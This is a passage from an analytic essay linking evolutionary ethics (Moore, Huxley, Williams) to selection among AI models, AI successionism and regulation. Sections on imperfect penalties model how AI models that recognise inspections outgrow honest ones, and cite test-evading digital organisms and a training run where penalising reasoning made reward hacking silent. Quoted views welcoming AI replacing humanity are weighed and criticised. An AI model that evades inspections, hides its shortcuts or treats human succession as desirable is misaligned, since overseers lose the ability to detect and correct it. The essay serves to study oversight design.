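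Hume also denied that the word "natural" could distinguish virtue from vice. If "natural" means "not miraculous", both are natural. If it means "common", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality. If it means "not produced by design", neither is natural, because people perform good and bad actions on purpose. So calling selection "natural" gives no reason to approve of its results.

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer is the usual example of someone who ignored this gap. He argued that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it evolves from fighting towards peaceful cooperation. G. E. Moore replied in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Spencer had at most shown such conduct to be more evolved, and had left out the step from "more evolved" to "better". Darwin's theory does not supply that step, because "survival of the fittest", as Moore read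 it, means only the survival of those fittest to survive. The theory would explain equally well how a cooling Earth could wipe out humans and spare a species we think far inferior.

Moore called the error the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that goodness was simple and could not be analysed in non-moral terms. The fallacy is therefore a mistake about what "good" means, whereas Hume objected to a missing step in an inference. A reader who rejects Moore's theory of goodness can still accept his criticism of Spencer, because Spencer's argument lacks that step whether or not the theory is right.

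Moore admitted that Spencer's main view was probably a different one, that pleasure is what makes life good and evolution shows how to get more of it. Moore objected that more life does not always bring more pleasure. If 100 people each enjoy 10 units of pleasure, the total is 1,000. If 500 people each enjoy one unit, there is five times as much life but half as much pleasure. Fitness has the same limitation as a guide to value, because it measures the number of copies and not what the copies do or experience.

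Evolution can still inform ethics without any fallacy, and Moore described three ways. People might judge that evolution has, on the whole, brought improvement, or they might find that more evolved conduct usually happens to be better. Both claims require them to decide first what is better, and after that they hardly need evolution as a guide. The third way is more practical, because knowledge of evolution can help people learn which goals are attainable and how to reach them. For instance, a developer who wants candid models needs to know whether customers reward flattery.

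### Huxley's case for opposing selection

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, accepted that selection acts on people and argued that morality requires them to resist it. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), he observed that the strongest and most self-assertive people tend to trample the weak. Human ancestors had succeeded partly through cunning and ferocity, which became defects once people lived in organised societies. He thought moral feelings had evolved too, but this gave them no special authority, because the immoral feelings of thieves and murderers had evolved in the same way.

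Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that a society makes ethical progress by "combating" natural selection, not by imitating it or running away from it. He thought the aim should be "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

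Huxley also made the empirical claim that such resistance can work. He argued that law and custom had restrained the struggle for existence in every society, and that people had turned a relative of the wolf into a guardian of sheep. He did not expect a final victory, because a few centuries of civilisation could not subdue tendencies that had formed over millions of years.

Under Price's broad definition, some of what Huxley calls combat is still selection, but with a different selector. He mentions that societies hang violent criminals, which removes some people and spares others according to their behavior. A shepherd who keeps the gentlest dogs is also selecting. Feeding everyone during a famine instead weakens selection by narrowing the gap in survival between strong and weak. Huxley's hope of helping as many as possible to survive fits better with weakening selection than with changing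 the selector, but his examples of success include both.

In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, the evolutionary biologist George Williams (1988) argued that Huxley judged nature too leniently by calling it morally indifferent. Williams thought this described lightning but not a rattlesnake, which has weapons precisely fitted to producing a victim. He did not accuse snakes of evil intentions. He condemned natural selection in the same sense that pacifists call war immoral because of what it regularly does to people, even when nobody intended all of it.

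Williams had evidence that Huxley lacked. In one colony of ground squirrels, other ground squirrels killed about 8% of the young, and in a colony of prairie dogs, infanticide affected nearly half of the litters. Selection among groups seemed no better to Williams, because some groups succeed by driving others to extinction. He thought calling that morally superior would be like preferring systematic genocide to random murder.

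He summed up his view as "what is, in the biological world, normally ought not". His argument relies on the facts and on the premise that suffering and killing are bad, which he expected his readers to share. He therefore avoided Spencer's mistake in reverse, which would have been to infer his view from the facts alone.

Two of the published responses disagreed with different parts of Williams's case. Cobb (1988), in *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, argued that moral judgements of nature are inappropriate, and that people should extend their feeling of kinship to all humanity instead of treating that feeling as an enemy of justice. Hrdy (1988), in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, doubted that people could do what Williams asked. She admired those who rebel against selfish genes but thought their task "very nearly insurmountable", since any widely acceptable morality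 would reflect selection for selfishness and favouritism towards relatives. Williams, in *Reply to Comments*, agreed that widening human sympathy takes constant effort but still denied that evolution is consistently good.

His own hope was that selection is powerful but "abysmally stupid". It cannot foresee what people will do with the abilities it produces. Hands that evolved for swinging through trees can turn doorknobs, and feelings that evolved for helping relatives can lead people to help strangers. This hope applies to blind selection but is much weaker where the selector can plan. A company selling an addictive chatbot, for example, can anticipate opposition and prepare for it.

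Williams extended his warning to culture. He noted that cigarette smoking had spread faster in many populations than sound public health practices, because a habit only has to be easy to pass on. He thought cultural selection might be slightly less deplorable than genetic selection, since people can sometimes foresee the effects of a new habit. But he wanted people to resist the harmful institutions that cultural selection favours, as well as harmful instincts.

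### Inferring facts from wishes

The reverse of Spencer's mistake is to infer what happens from what ought to happen. The Daily Omnivore's *Moralistic Fallacy* (2012) defines this fallacy as assuming that whatever is desirable is found in nature. In *The moralistic fallacy* (1978), the microbiologist Bernard Davis used the phrase when discussing whether moral objections should block scientific research.

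Williams gives examples from natural history. Some naturalists described animals' fights over territory as a sensible form of birth control. In a book on Antarctic penguins, one writer reported that gangs of "hooligans" killed stray chicks, but declined to describe their crimes, saying these should "find no place in this book".

Hardly anyone openly argues that competition cannot favour deceptive AI models because the consequences would be terrible. A more tempting form of this fallacy is to conclude that harmful traits will not spread because the people who choose the models mean well. Egg producers did not want hens that killed each other, and OpenAI did not want a model that flattered people, but both selected for something else and got the harmful trait as well. Good intentions are evidence that a harmful trait will not spread only if the people who have them can detect the trait, control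 which models get copied and afford to reject models that sell. Boudry and Friederich do not commit this fallacy, since they base their case on who controls AI's reproduction.

People can also make the opposite error and judge an outcome more probable because it is frightening. A 5% chance that selection will produce AI nobody can control is still 5% whether the result would be a nuisance or human extinction. The severity of the result matters for how much to spend on prevention. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This is a claim about what to do, and it can be reasonable even if the worst outcome is unlikely.

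### The case for AI successors

Some people expect AI to replace humanity and welcome the prospect. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) of a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended a similar view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The founders of e/acc also make this forecast and judge the outcome to be good.

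| | Forecast | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots will surpass humans and design their own successors | They could be a "worthy successor" to humanity |
| Sutton | AI or AI-enhanced humans will end up with most power | People should take pride in this, as in their children's success |
| Beff Jezos and bayeslord | Physics and markets favour ever more intelligent systems | People should help the process along |

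Sutton's forecast has four steps: no government or shared outlook directs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the last is doubtful as a general rule. The cleverest person in a company often does not own it, because ownership also depends on law and inheritance. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, imagines superintelligent robots that serve people for generations. Humans deny them the vote, tax their industries and live comfortably on the proceeds, while minds that want to grow without limit have to leave for space. Moravec may be too optimistic about this arrangement, but if it could last, greater intelligence would exist without political power and Sutton's conclusion would not follow.

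Sutton also expects an "age of design", in which AIs design other AIs and nothing interesting reproduces by copying itself. That would not end selection, because designs would still satisfy the Lewontin conditions if some obtained more computing power than others and built successors that resembled them.

Jezos and bayeslord base their forecast on thermodynamics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all examples. In their view, regulators cannot control such a complex system because they have too little information and rely on models that are too simple. They also argue that regulation slows adaptation by suppressing variation, citing Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness.

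But higher fitness does not necessarily mean greater welfare. In the earlier example of two AI models, average fitness rose as more systems hid their failures. The theorem gives no reason to think that faster adaptation is better for anyone, and Harris's result suggests that the theorem may not hold for AIs that design successors unlike themselves. The point about regulators' ignorance is more serious, although it counts more against detailed central planning than against a simple prohibition.

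The jump from predicting an outcome to endorsing it is especially abrupt when Jezos and bayeslord call on people to follow the "will of the universe". In a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader told a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe wills her death so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to withhold treatment.

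A better argument for succession does not depend on the forecast. The things people value most about humanity, such as understanding, invention and perhaps consciousness, may not require a human body. Jezos and bayeslord compare the insistence on human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had prevented its descendants from becoming something else. Parents already expect their children to outlive them and to hold values the parents find strange. If AIs understood more than people and had better lives, preferring humans merely because they are human might look like prejudice. On this argument, people should welcome such successors even if they could easily prevent them.

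This argument applies only to successors that actually have these qualities. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* says that it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe, and that only a small subset of useful information processing may be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord expect unconscious "zombie" intelligences to lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence. Chess programs, which few people think are conscious, already defeat every grandmaster.

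Patel made a related objection when he told Sutton that regarding AIs as our offspring does not help, because Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind he was agreeing to. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat a child, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm but not planning its whole career.

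By the end of the conversation, Sutton had added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. If most people do not want AI to replace humanity, a few companies that went ahead anyway would be imposing that change.

Other critics have tried to explain why the idea appeals to people. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideologies will spread if they relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as heroic, desirable or inevitable. Kulveit lists the idea that our obsolescence is "destiny rather than defeat" as one such comfort. On a podcast hosted by Sean Illing, the writer Sigal Samuel argued that the movement borrows old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

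Given these explanations, the movement's popularity is poor evidence for its conclusions, because a comforting belief could spread equally well whether it is true or false. The explanations don't show that the conclusions are false. The popularity of views held by the movement's opponents is poor evidence too, since frightening stories about AI also attract attention.

### Whether inevitability makes objections pointless

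If succession is inevitable, objecting to it may seem pointless. Philosophers usually credit Immanuel Kant with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Huxley similarly tied duty to ability when he said that people should use whatever power they have to make things better. On this principle, people would have no duty to prevent succession if they were unable to.

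But it would not follow that succession is good. Everyone dies eventually, and most deaths are still bad. Nor would it follow that people have no duties at all. They might still be able to influence when succession happens, what the successors are like and how they treat the remaining humans, just as doctors can often postpone death and make it less painful.

Even if loss of control to AI is "inevitable over time," precautions can make a large difference to how soon it happens. Suppose its chance is 5% each year, and precautions would lower that to 2.5%. Loss of control is almost certain within 500 years either way, but its probability within the next 20 years is 64% without the precautions and 40% with them. The average wait also doubles, from 20 years to 40, giving people more time to prepare or to find ways to reduce the risk further.

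Forecasts of this kind also depend on conditions. Moore noted that natural selection is a law about what happens under certain circumstances, whereas the progress Spencer admired was a historical process that might stop or reverse if circumstances changed. People's decisions are among the circumstances that determine which AI spreads, so a forecast that assumes nobody will interfere cannot be a reason not to.

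Sutton's first step, that no authority governs humanity as a whole, shows at most that no one could stop succession alone. Voters can likewise choose a government together, though none of them can choose it alone. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist the trend will be outcompeted, but also proposes ways to counteract it. These positions are consistent if resistance fails when one company or country tries it alone but can succeed when many act together.

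Jezos and bayeslord want people to accelerate the process, which makes sense only if human effort can change its speed. They would need a further argument to show that people can speed it up but not slow it down.

The principle would count against objectors if no group could change even the timing or terms of succession. A campaign to prevent succession would then waste effort, and people could reasonably do no more than regret it. Neither Sutton's four steps nor the thermodynamic argument rules out that kind of influence.

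### When an objection changes what spreads

People's objections become part of the selection process when somebody acts on them. Consider again model B, which hides its failures and grows by 20% in each round while the candid model A stays level. Now suppose some of B's customers object to its dishonesty and stop using it. If they drop a share $q$ of its copies in each round, B's growth factor becomes

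$$w_B = 1.2\,(1-q)$$

The results below are for one round, starting with fifty copies of each and assuming that customers who leave B do not switch to A.

| Copies of B dropped | B's growth factor | B's share after one round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 54.5% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| 16.7% | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 25% | 0.90 | 47.4% |

B's share falls only if customers drop more than one in six of its copies. If the customers who drop B all switch to A, dropping one in twelve is enough to stop B's share from growing in this first round. A survey in which 90% of customers disapproved of B would not affect its share if they all kept using it and nobody else acted on the result.

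Staff can also act on an objection by refusing to build a product, leaving, or blocking a release if they have that power. Expert testers' doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 did not reduce its use, because the company released it anyway. OpenAI withdrew the update days later in response to similar concerns. Voters can change a product's fitness by electing a government that taxes or forbids it, and courts can do so by making its owner pay for the harm it causes. Objections can also lead a company to change its product because it expects a lawsuit or a new law.

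Acting on an objection doesn't guarantee the intended result. If customers leave whenever a model admits a mistake, they reward models that hide mistakes, although they object to the mistakes themselves. Objections can also preserve a model that its developer wants to retire. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the people who objected kept it in use for about six more months.

Moravec's forecast suggests where customers' influence might end. He expects customers, taxes and laws to shape the robots that live among people, since companies will have to please human buyers to survive. He expects the machines that mine, manufacture and explore to adapt mainly to the physical world, because people do not choose them for how they treat humans. If AI systems increasingly sell to other AI systems, fewer will depend on human approval. Moravec also expects robot companies to study their customers closely enough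 to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Customers might then never want to reject a harmful product, even if they could.

Objections can fail because people believe they are pointless. Suppose B would lose 20% of its copies each round if every customer who objects to it left. Its growth factor would fall to 0.96, and it would decline relative to A. If half of those customers stay because they think B's success is inevitable, B loses only 10% of its copies, its growth factor is 1.08, and it continues to spread.

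## How an institution can weaken, redirect or stop selection

Customers who object to model B slow its spread only while they avoid it. An institution, such as a law, a regulator or a professional standard, can keep up the pressure after the public has stopped paying attention. It has three ways to change which traits become common.

- It can stop selection on a trait by removing one of the Lewontin conditions. If every model had to report its failures through the same standard component, models would not vary in candour. If developers had to build each new model from a version that never hid its failures, successors would not inherit the habit. If hiding failures won no extra customers, it would make no difference to fitness.
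- It can redirect selection by changing which trait is fitter, so that candid models spread faster than those that hide their failures.
- It can offset selection by altering what models pass on. B still gains more customers than A, but developers have to retrain some copies of B to report their failures.

In the Price equation, redirecting selection reverses the sign of the selection term, while offsetting selection leaves that term unchanged and makes the transmission term negative. Stopping selection on candour would not stop selection on price or speed. A standard component also carries a risk, because a fault in it would affect every model at once.

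A measure may also weaken selection without stopping it. Suppose a rule slows switching between suppliers and so halves B's advantage, from 20% to 10%. After ten rounds, 72% of systems hide their failures instead of 86%, and the share reaches 86% after about 19 rounds. The rule delays that outcome by about nine rounds, which helps only if somebody uses the time to take another measure.

### How strong a measure has to be

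The example again starts with 50 copies of A and 50 of B. After one round, 60 of the 110 systems are B. To bring B back to half, developers have to retrain five of those 60 copies, or 8.3%. If they retrain more than that, B's share falls even though B still attracts more customers.

The 8.3% applies only when B has half the market. If B's share at the start of a round is $p$, the fraction $m$ of its copies that developers must retrain to keep that share steady is

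$$m = \frac{1-p}{6}$$

Developers have to retrain 16.5% of B's copies in each round to hold B at 1% of the market, but only 1.7% to hold it at 90%, because by then B has few competitors left to take customers from. A constant retraining rate therefore eliminates B only if it is at least one in six, and at any lower rate B settles at a stable share.

| Copies of B retrained each round | Share of systems that hide failures in the long run |
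|---|---|
| 5% | 70% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 16.7% or more | 0% |

Biologists use the term mutation–selection balance for the point at which mutation introduces harmful variants as fast as selection removes them. For a similar reason, developers can retrain against a fault in every release and still never get rid of it.

A penalty works like the loss of customers in the earlier example, by reducing B's fitness. Let $d$ be the chance that a regulator detects B's dishonesty in a given round, and $s$ the share of its deployments that B loses if that happens. On average, B's growth factor becomes

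$$w_B = 1.2\,(1-ds)$$

The penalty cancels B's advantage when $ds$ reaches one sixth, and above that it redirects selection towards A. If B loses all its deployments when caught, the regulator has to catch it one sixth of the time to cancel the advantage. If B loses half of them, the regulator has to catch it a third of the time. If B loses only a tenth, it keeps growing faster than A even if the regulator catches it every time.

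### Penalties that spread evasion

Suppose the regulator catches 25% of ordinary copies of B in each round, and a caught copy loses all its deployments. B's growth factor falls to $1.2 \times 0.75 = 0.90$, so it declines. Now suppose one copy of B recognises inspections and behaves candidly during them, so the regulator catches this version only 5% of the time. Its growth factor is $1.2 \times 0.95 = 1.14$. The rule that removes ordinary B therefore leaves evasive B growing faster than the honest model.

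The table starts with 50 copies of A, 49 of ordinary B and one of evasive B.

| Round | A | Ordinary B | Evasive B | Share that hide failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 4 | 29% |
| 20 | 50 | 6 | 14 | 28% |
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 51 | 51% |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 189 | 79% |

For about the first fifteen rounds, the rule seems to work, and for a while it does. The regulator's statistics keep looking good for longer. The share of all systems that the regulator catches falls from about 12% in the first round to about 3% in round 30, even though slightly more systems are hiding their failures by then than at the start.

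Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect this result in general. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they compare attempts to control evolving AI with the widespread use of antibiotics, which promotes resistance. They argue that any control that is less than 100% efficient will select for the ability to get around it. Boudry, whose dispute with them over domestication was partly about human control, accepts this for AI that reproduces in the wild. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes a stronger claim in its account of their paper, saying that imperfect control selects "most strongly" for traits that enable escape.

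That is true of the example above, where evasion multiplies B's growth by 1.27 and hiding failures multiplies it by 1.2, but not of every imperfect control. Evasion is rewarded most when the regulator catches many ordinary copies but few evasive ones. If it caught 5% of ordinary copies and 1% of evasive ones, evasion would multiply B's growth by only about 1.04, much less than hiding failures does.

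Control also doesn't have to be perfect to work. Evasive B stops outgrowing A if the regulator catches it one time in six, or if evasion slows its growth by at least 12.3%. A regulator should therefore judge a rule by how it affects the variant that is hardest to catch, because the average detection rate is a poor predictor of which variants will remain after thirty rounds.

*Recognition–decision–execution*, a paper on the design of antimicrobial systems, notes that even doses too low to stop bacteria growing can select for resistant ones. *Coexist or eliminate?* reports that treatments that disarm bacteria without killing them may slow resistance, especially if they bind to several sites, because a microbe would need several mutations at once to escape, but it adds that this approach is "not evolution-proof".

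Farmers have also learned to contain some pests instead of trying to eradicate them. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports a widespread belief in agriculture that containment can slow or even halt the loss of effective pesticides. Its analysis of medical treatment finds cases where containment would help and others where aggressive treatment would work for longer, even if it eventually fails. Containment can work because susceptible pests compete with resistant ones. For AI, the competitor worth protecting is A. When a regulator removes ordinary B, it needs B's customers to move to A. If they move to evasive B instead, the removal has helped the version the regulator cannot catch.

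AI models differ from bacteria in two ways, one that helps regulators and one that hinders them. First, a regulator who catches one copy of a model can recall every identical copy, whereas killing one bacterium doesn't help a doctor find the others. If each of 50 copies had an independent 5% chance of failing inspection, the chance of catching at least one would be 92%. However, identical copies probably evade the same inspection in the same way, so inspecting all 50 may reveal little more than inspecting one. Second, bacteria have to wait for a useful mutation, but an engineer can write an evasive feature on purpose, and a capable AI may work one out.

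### Tests that a product can recognise

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing this software in its diesel cars.

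Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen model exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. In the terms of the toy case, the chance of detection was close to zero in the laboratory and close to one on the road. Changing the test raised that chance, which a larger fine could not have done.

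But Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, and regulators could eventually trace it to code that particular people had written. During training, a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and no single line of code would contain that habit.

Through selection alone, digital organisms in a program called Avida evolved the ability to detect a test and behave differently during it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to see what would happen in a population that could not evolve faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the population rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop replicating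 when they received them, so they were not deleted.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but the organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the real environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

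This is the purest case of a rule that selects for evasion, because nobody designed the organisms to cheat and they were unaware of the test. But it is remote from commercial AI. Avida organisms replicate through many generations within one experiment, and Ofria could watch every one of them, whereas AI developers release a few models a year and cannot see everything that customers do with them. Still, Ofria's experience and the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars both suggest that it is better to measure behaviour in use than to improve a separate test.

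Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a current type of AI model. A small training run, separate from any production model, penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning before it answered. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions associated with "reward hacking" (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 26% more common over the run, while words about hacking became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

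Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If the telltale features track the number of shortcuts, those 100 had grown to about 126 by the end, of which 46 were silent. An overseer who relied on the model's own admissions would have seen the count fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was improving.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison links the drop in mentions to the penalty, but not the 26% rise, which may have come from ordinary training rewarding shortcuts that worked. Selection here took place among patterns inside one model, the looser sense that Mallen and Shlegeris use, rather than among models competing for users. A law that fined developers for every bad intention found in a model's written reasoning would give them a reason to apply this kind of penalty.

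Boudry is more optimistic about the incentives. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition to release models has also led companies to build better alignment tools, and that models score better on alignment tests than they used to. Both honest improvement and evasive B would produce better scores, so the claim needs support from measurements that models cannot tell apart from ordinary work.

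### Aviation and nuclear power

Dangerous industries have become safer under competition. Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that market pressure does not have to erode safety if customers care about it and regulation and liability penalize companies that neglect it.

Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that a passenger boarding a commercial flight in the decade from 1968 had a one in 350,000 chance of being killed, averaged worldwide. From 2018 to 2022, they put the chance at one in 13.7 million. This is a 39-fold reduction in risk, or about 7% a year for nearly half a century.

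Boudry and Friederich credit much of airline safety to passengers, who avoid airlines they consider unsafe. They mention Pan Am, which went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in its security and led to expensive legal settlements. But few passengers can compare the maintenance of two airlines, and much of the safety comes from regulation. A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies it, which prevents some designs from being copied at all. When investigators find a fault in a type already in service, regulators can order every operator to repair it. Such an order is a form of offsetting, and it applies to every copy whether or not customers know about the fault.

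The Boeing 737 MAX is the main recent exception. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its final report (2020) that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about its flight-control software from the regulator and pilots. The aircraft had passed certification despite a flaw in that software. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. This was a severe penalty, but it came only after the second crash. A regulator can learn from failures this way only if the first ones leave most people alive.

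Boudry and Friederich point to nuclear power's deaths per unit of energy. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) puts the figure at about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear electricity and about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. This comparison shows that nuclear power is safer than coal, but not that competition or regulation made it safer over time.

As evidence of the trend, they cite calculated rates of reactor core damage. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* that American regulators require designs to achieve less than one such accident in 10,000 years of operation, and that the best existing plants achieve about one in a million. Those rates are theoretical. Five power reactors have melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation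 worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of the reactors in that record are old, and newer ones may well be much safer, but the gap is a reason to distrust a calculated risk that covers only the failures engineers thought of.

Strict rules can also do harm by favouring a worse competitor. Boudry and Friederich note that some analysts think excessive regulation has held the nuclear industry back. On the figures above, each terawatt-hour generated from coal instead of nuclear power causes about 25 more deaths. A rule on AI would do similar harm if it drove users from a careful company to a careless one that escaped the rule.

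Boudry and Friederich concede two differences that make AI harder to regulate. Reactor safety rules can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while a general AI system can fail in many ways, some of them unforeseen. Engineers also understand how reactors and aircraft work, but AI systems are largely opaque to their builders. They reply that neither difference gives a reason to expect selfish AI in particular. Many different people will test a widely used system against many different requirements, and breeders worked for centuries with animals whose biology they did not understand.

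The reply is fair about selfishness, but it does not restore the comparison with aviation. An aircraft flies the same whether or not an inspector is on board, while a model may behave differently if it can recognise an inspection. This difference seems to matter a great deal, since in the toy case the same rule removes a model that cannot recognise an inspection and spreads one that can. An airliner design also stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers for years. Lo and Zhao estimate that a cycle of AI training and release takes three months to a year, which leaves much less time to apply a lesson before the next model arrives, perhaps with different faults.

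### What current laws act on

The four laws most relevant to developers of leading AI models affect different quantities in the toy case. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes the powers that the European Commission gained on 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) covers that act and California's SB 53. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains the audits that Illinois will require under SB 315.

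| Law | Power or duty | What it changes in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Chance of detection |
| EU AI Act | It can restrict a model's access to the market | Share of deployments lost |
| EU AI Act | It can fine a provider 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The firm's profit |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Chance of detection |
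| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to \$1 million for a first violation | Chance of detection and, slightly, the firm's profit |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force from the start of 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Chance of detection |

The American laws mostly produce information. Only the European law lets an official reduce the number of copies in use. Its Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. The provider could reduce the risk by retraining the model, which would offset selection directly.

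The fines differ greatly in size. OpenAI's revenue was running at about \$50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). At that rate, New York's maximum fine for a first violation, \$1 million, equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a fine of three per cent of annual revenue, \$1.5 billion, equals about eleven days. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of those would earn \$1 million in less than a day.

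A fine deters a shortcut only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the shortcut earns. Suppose hiding failures adds 1% to OpenAI's revenue, or \$500 million a year, at no extra cost. A \$1.5 billion fine would deter the company only if it thought it had more than a one in three chance of paying, and a \$1 million fine would not deter it even if payment were certain.

Restricting market access affects the model directly, but it may not be enough to cancel the model's advantage. If a quarter of B's deployments are in the EU, a complete ban there removes only that quarter. The Commission would then have to detect B's dishonesty in two rounds out of three to cancel its 20% advantage. The threat of a ban is stronger if the company would change the model everywhere to keep its access to the EU market, as it might if running two versions were expensive.

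The Act's scope is also in dispute. Several companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests, before the tested versions had any ordinary customers. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Act governs which models spread on the market but not how companies choose among candidate models before that.

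Disclosure laws can have more effect than their fines alone would, because other people act on the information disclosed. If B's dishonesty has a one in three chance of leading to an incident report, and such a report would drive away half of B's customers, B's expected loss is one sixth of its customers. That is enough to erase its advantage, even if no regulator fines it.

Reporting rules can also reward companies for not looking for incidents. Suppose two companies' models each cause 20 serious incidents a year. One company searches its records carefully and reports 15. The other barely searches and reports three. A customer who compares the reports will think the second company's model is five times as safe, and the careful company will lose business. Independent audits could correct this if the auditors examine how hard each company searched, so the Illinois requirement is an important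 complement to the reporting rules. Whistleblower protection also helps, because staff often know about incidents that nobody wrote down.

Selection should be strongest among the many derivatives that people adapt from existing models and upload to Hugging Face, because a modest advantage matters far more there than among a few frontier lines. None of the three state laws reaches most of these derivatives, since the laws' main duties fall on large frontier developers and most of the people who make derivatives are individuals or small organisations. The laws can influence derivatives indirectly by improving the models they are made from, but only if the improvements survive later fine-tuning.

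### Assessing whether a system can evolve

Existing rules cover what a model can do and how its developer manages the risk. Rana and Singh think regulators should also assess whether the system around the model could sustain its own evolution. Their proposed "evolvability risk assessment" would examine the five properties described earlier, including the ability to start new copies and access to the outside world. Permission to release a system would depend on the results.

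They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. These would cover system prompts, memories, tools, adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), merged models, the reward models used in training and the settings of each deployment. They also list conditions for release:

- an agent must not obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision;
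- every variant must carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke;
- agents must run in restricted environments, with independent logs of their riskier actions;
- the developer must pass shutdown tests, specified in advance, which check that the agent still accepts correction in conditions unlike those of its training.

The lineage records are the best part of the proposal. Ofria controlled his digital organisms only after he tracked their lines of descent, and a regulator who found a dangerous behavior in one agent could use the records to find that agent's relatives. Revocable signatures would then let the developer switch off the whole branch, though only on computers that check signatures before running anything. The records would also give researchers some of the missing evidence about selection among AI systems.

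The shutdown tests are weaker because they have the same problem as Volkswagen's laboratory test. Rana and Singh call for "explicit thresholds", but most of their conditions are outright prohibitions and none contains a number. Many useful agents start temporary helper agents, and somebody still has to decide how long a helper may last and how much it may remember before it counts as offspring.

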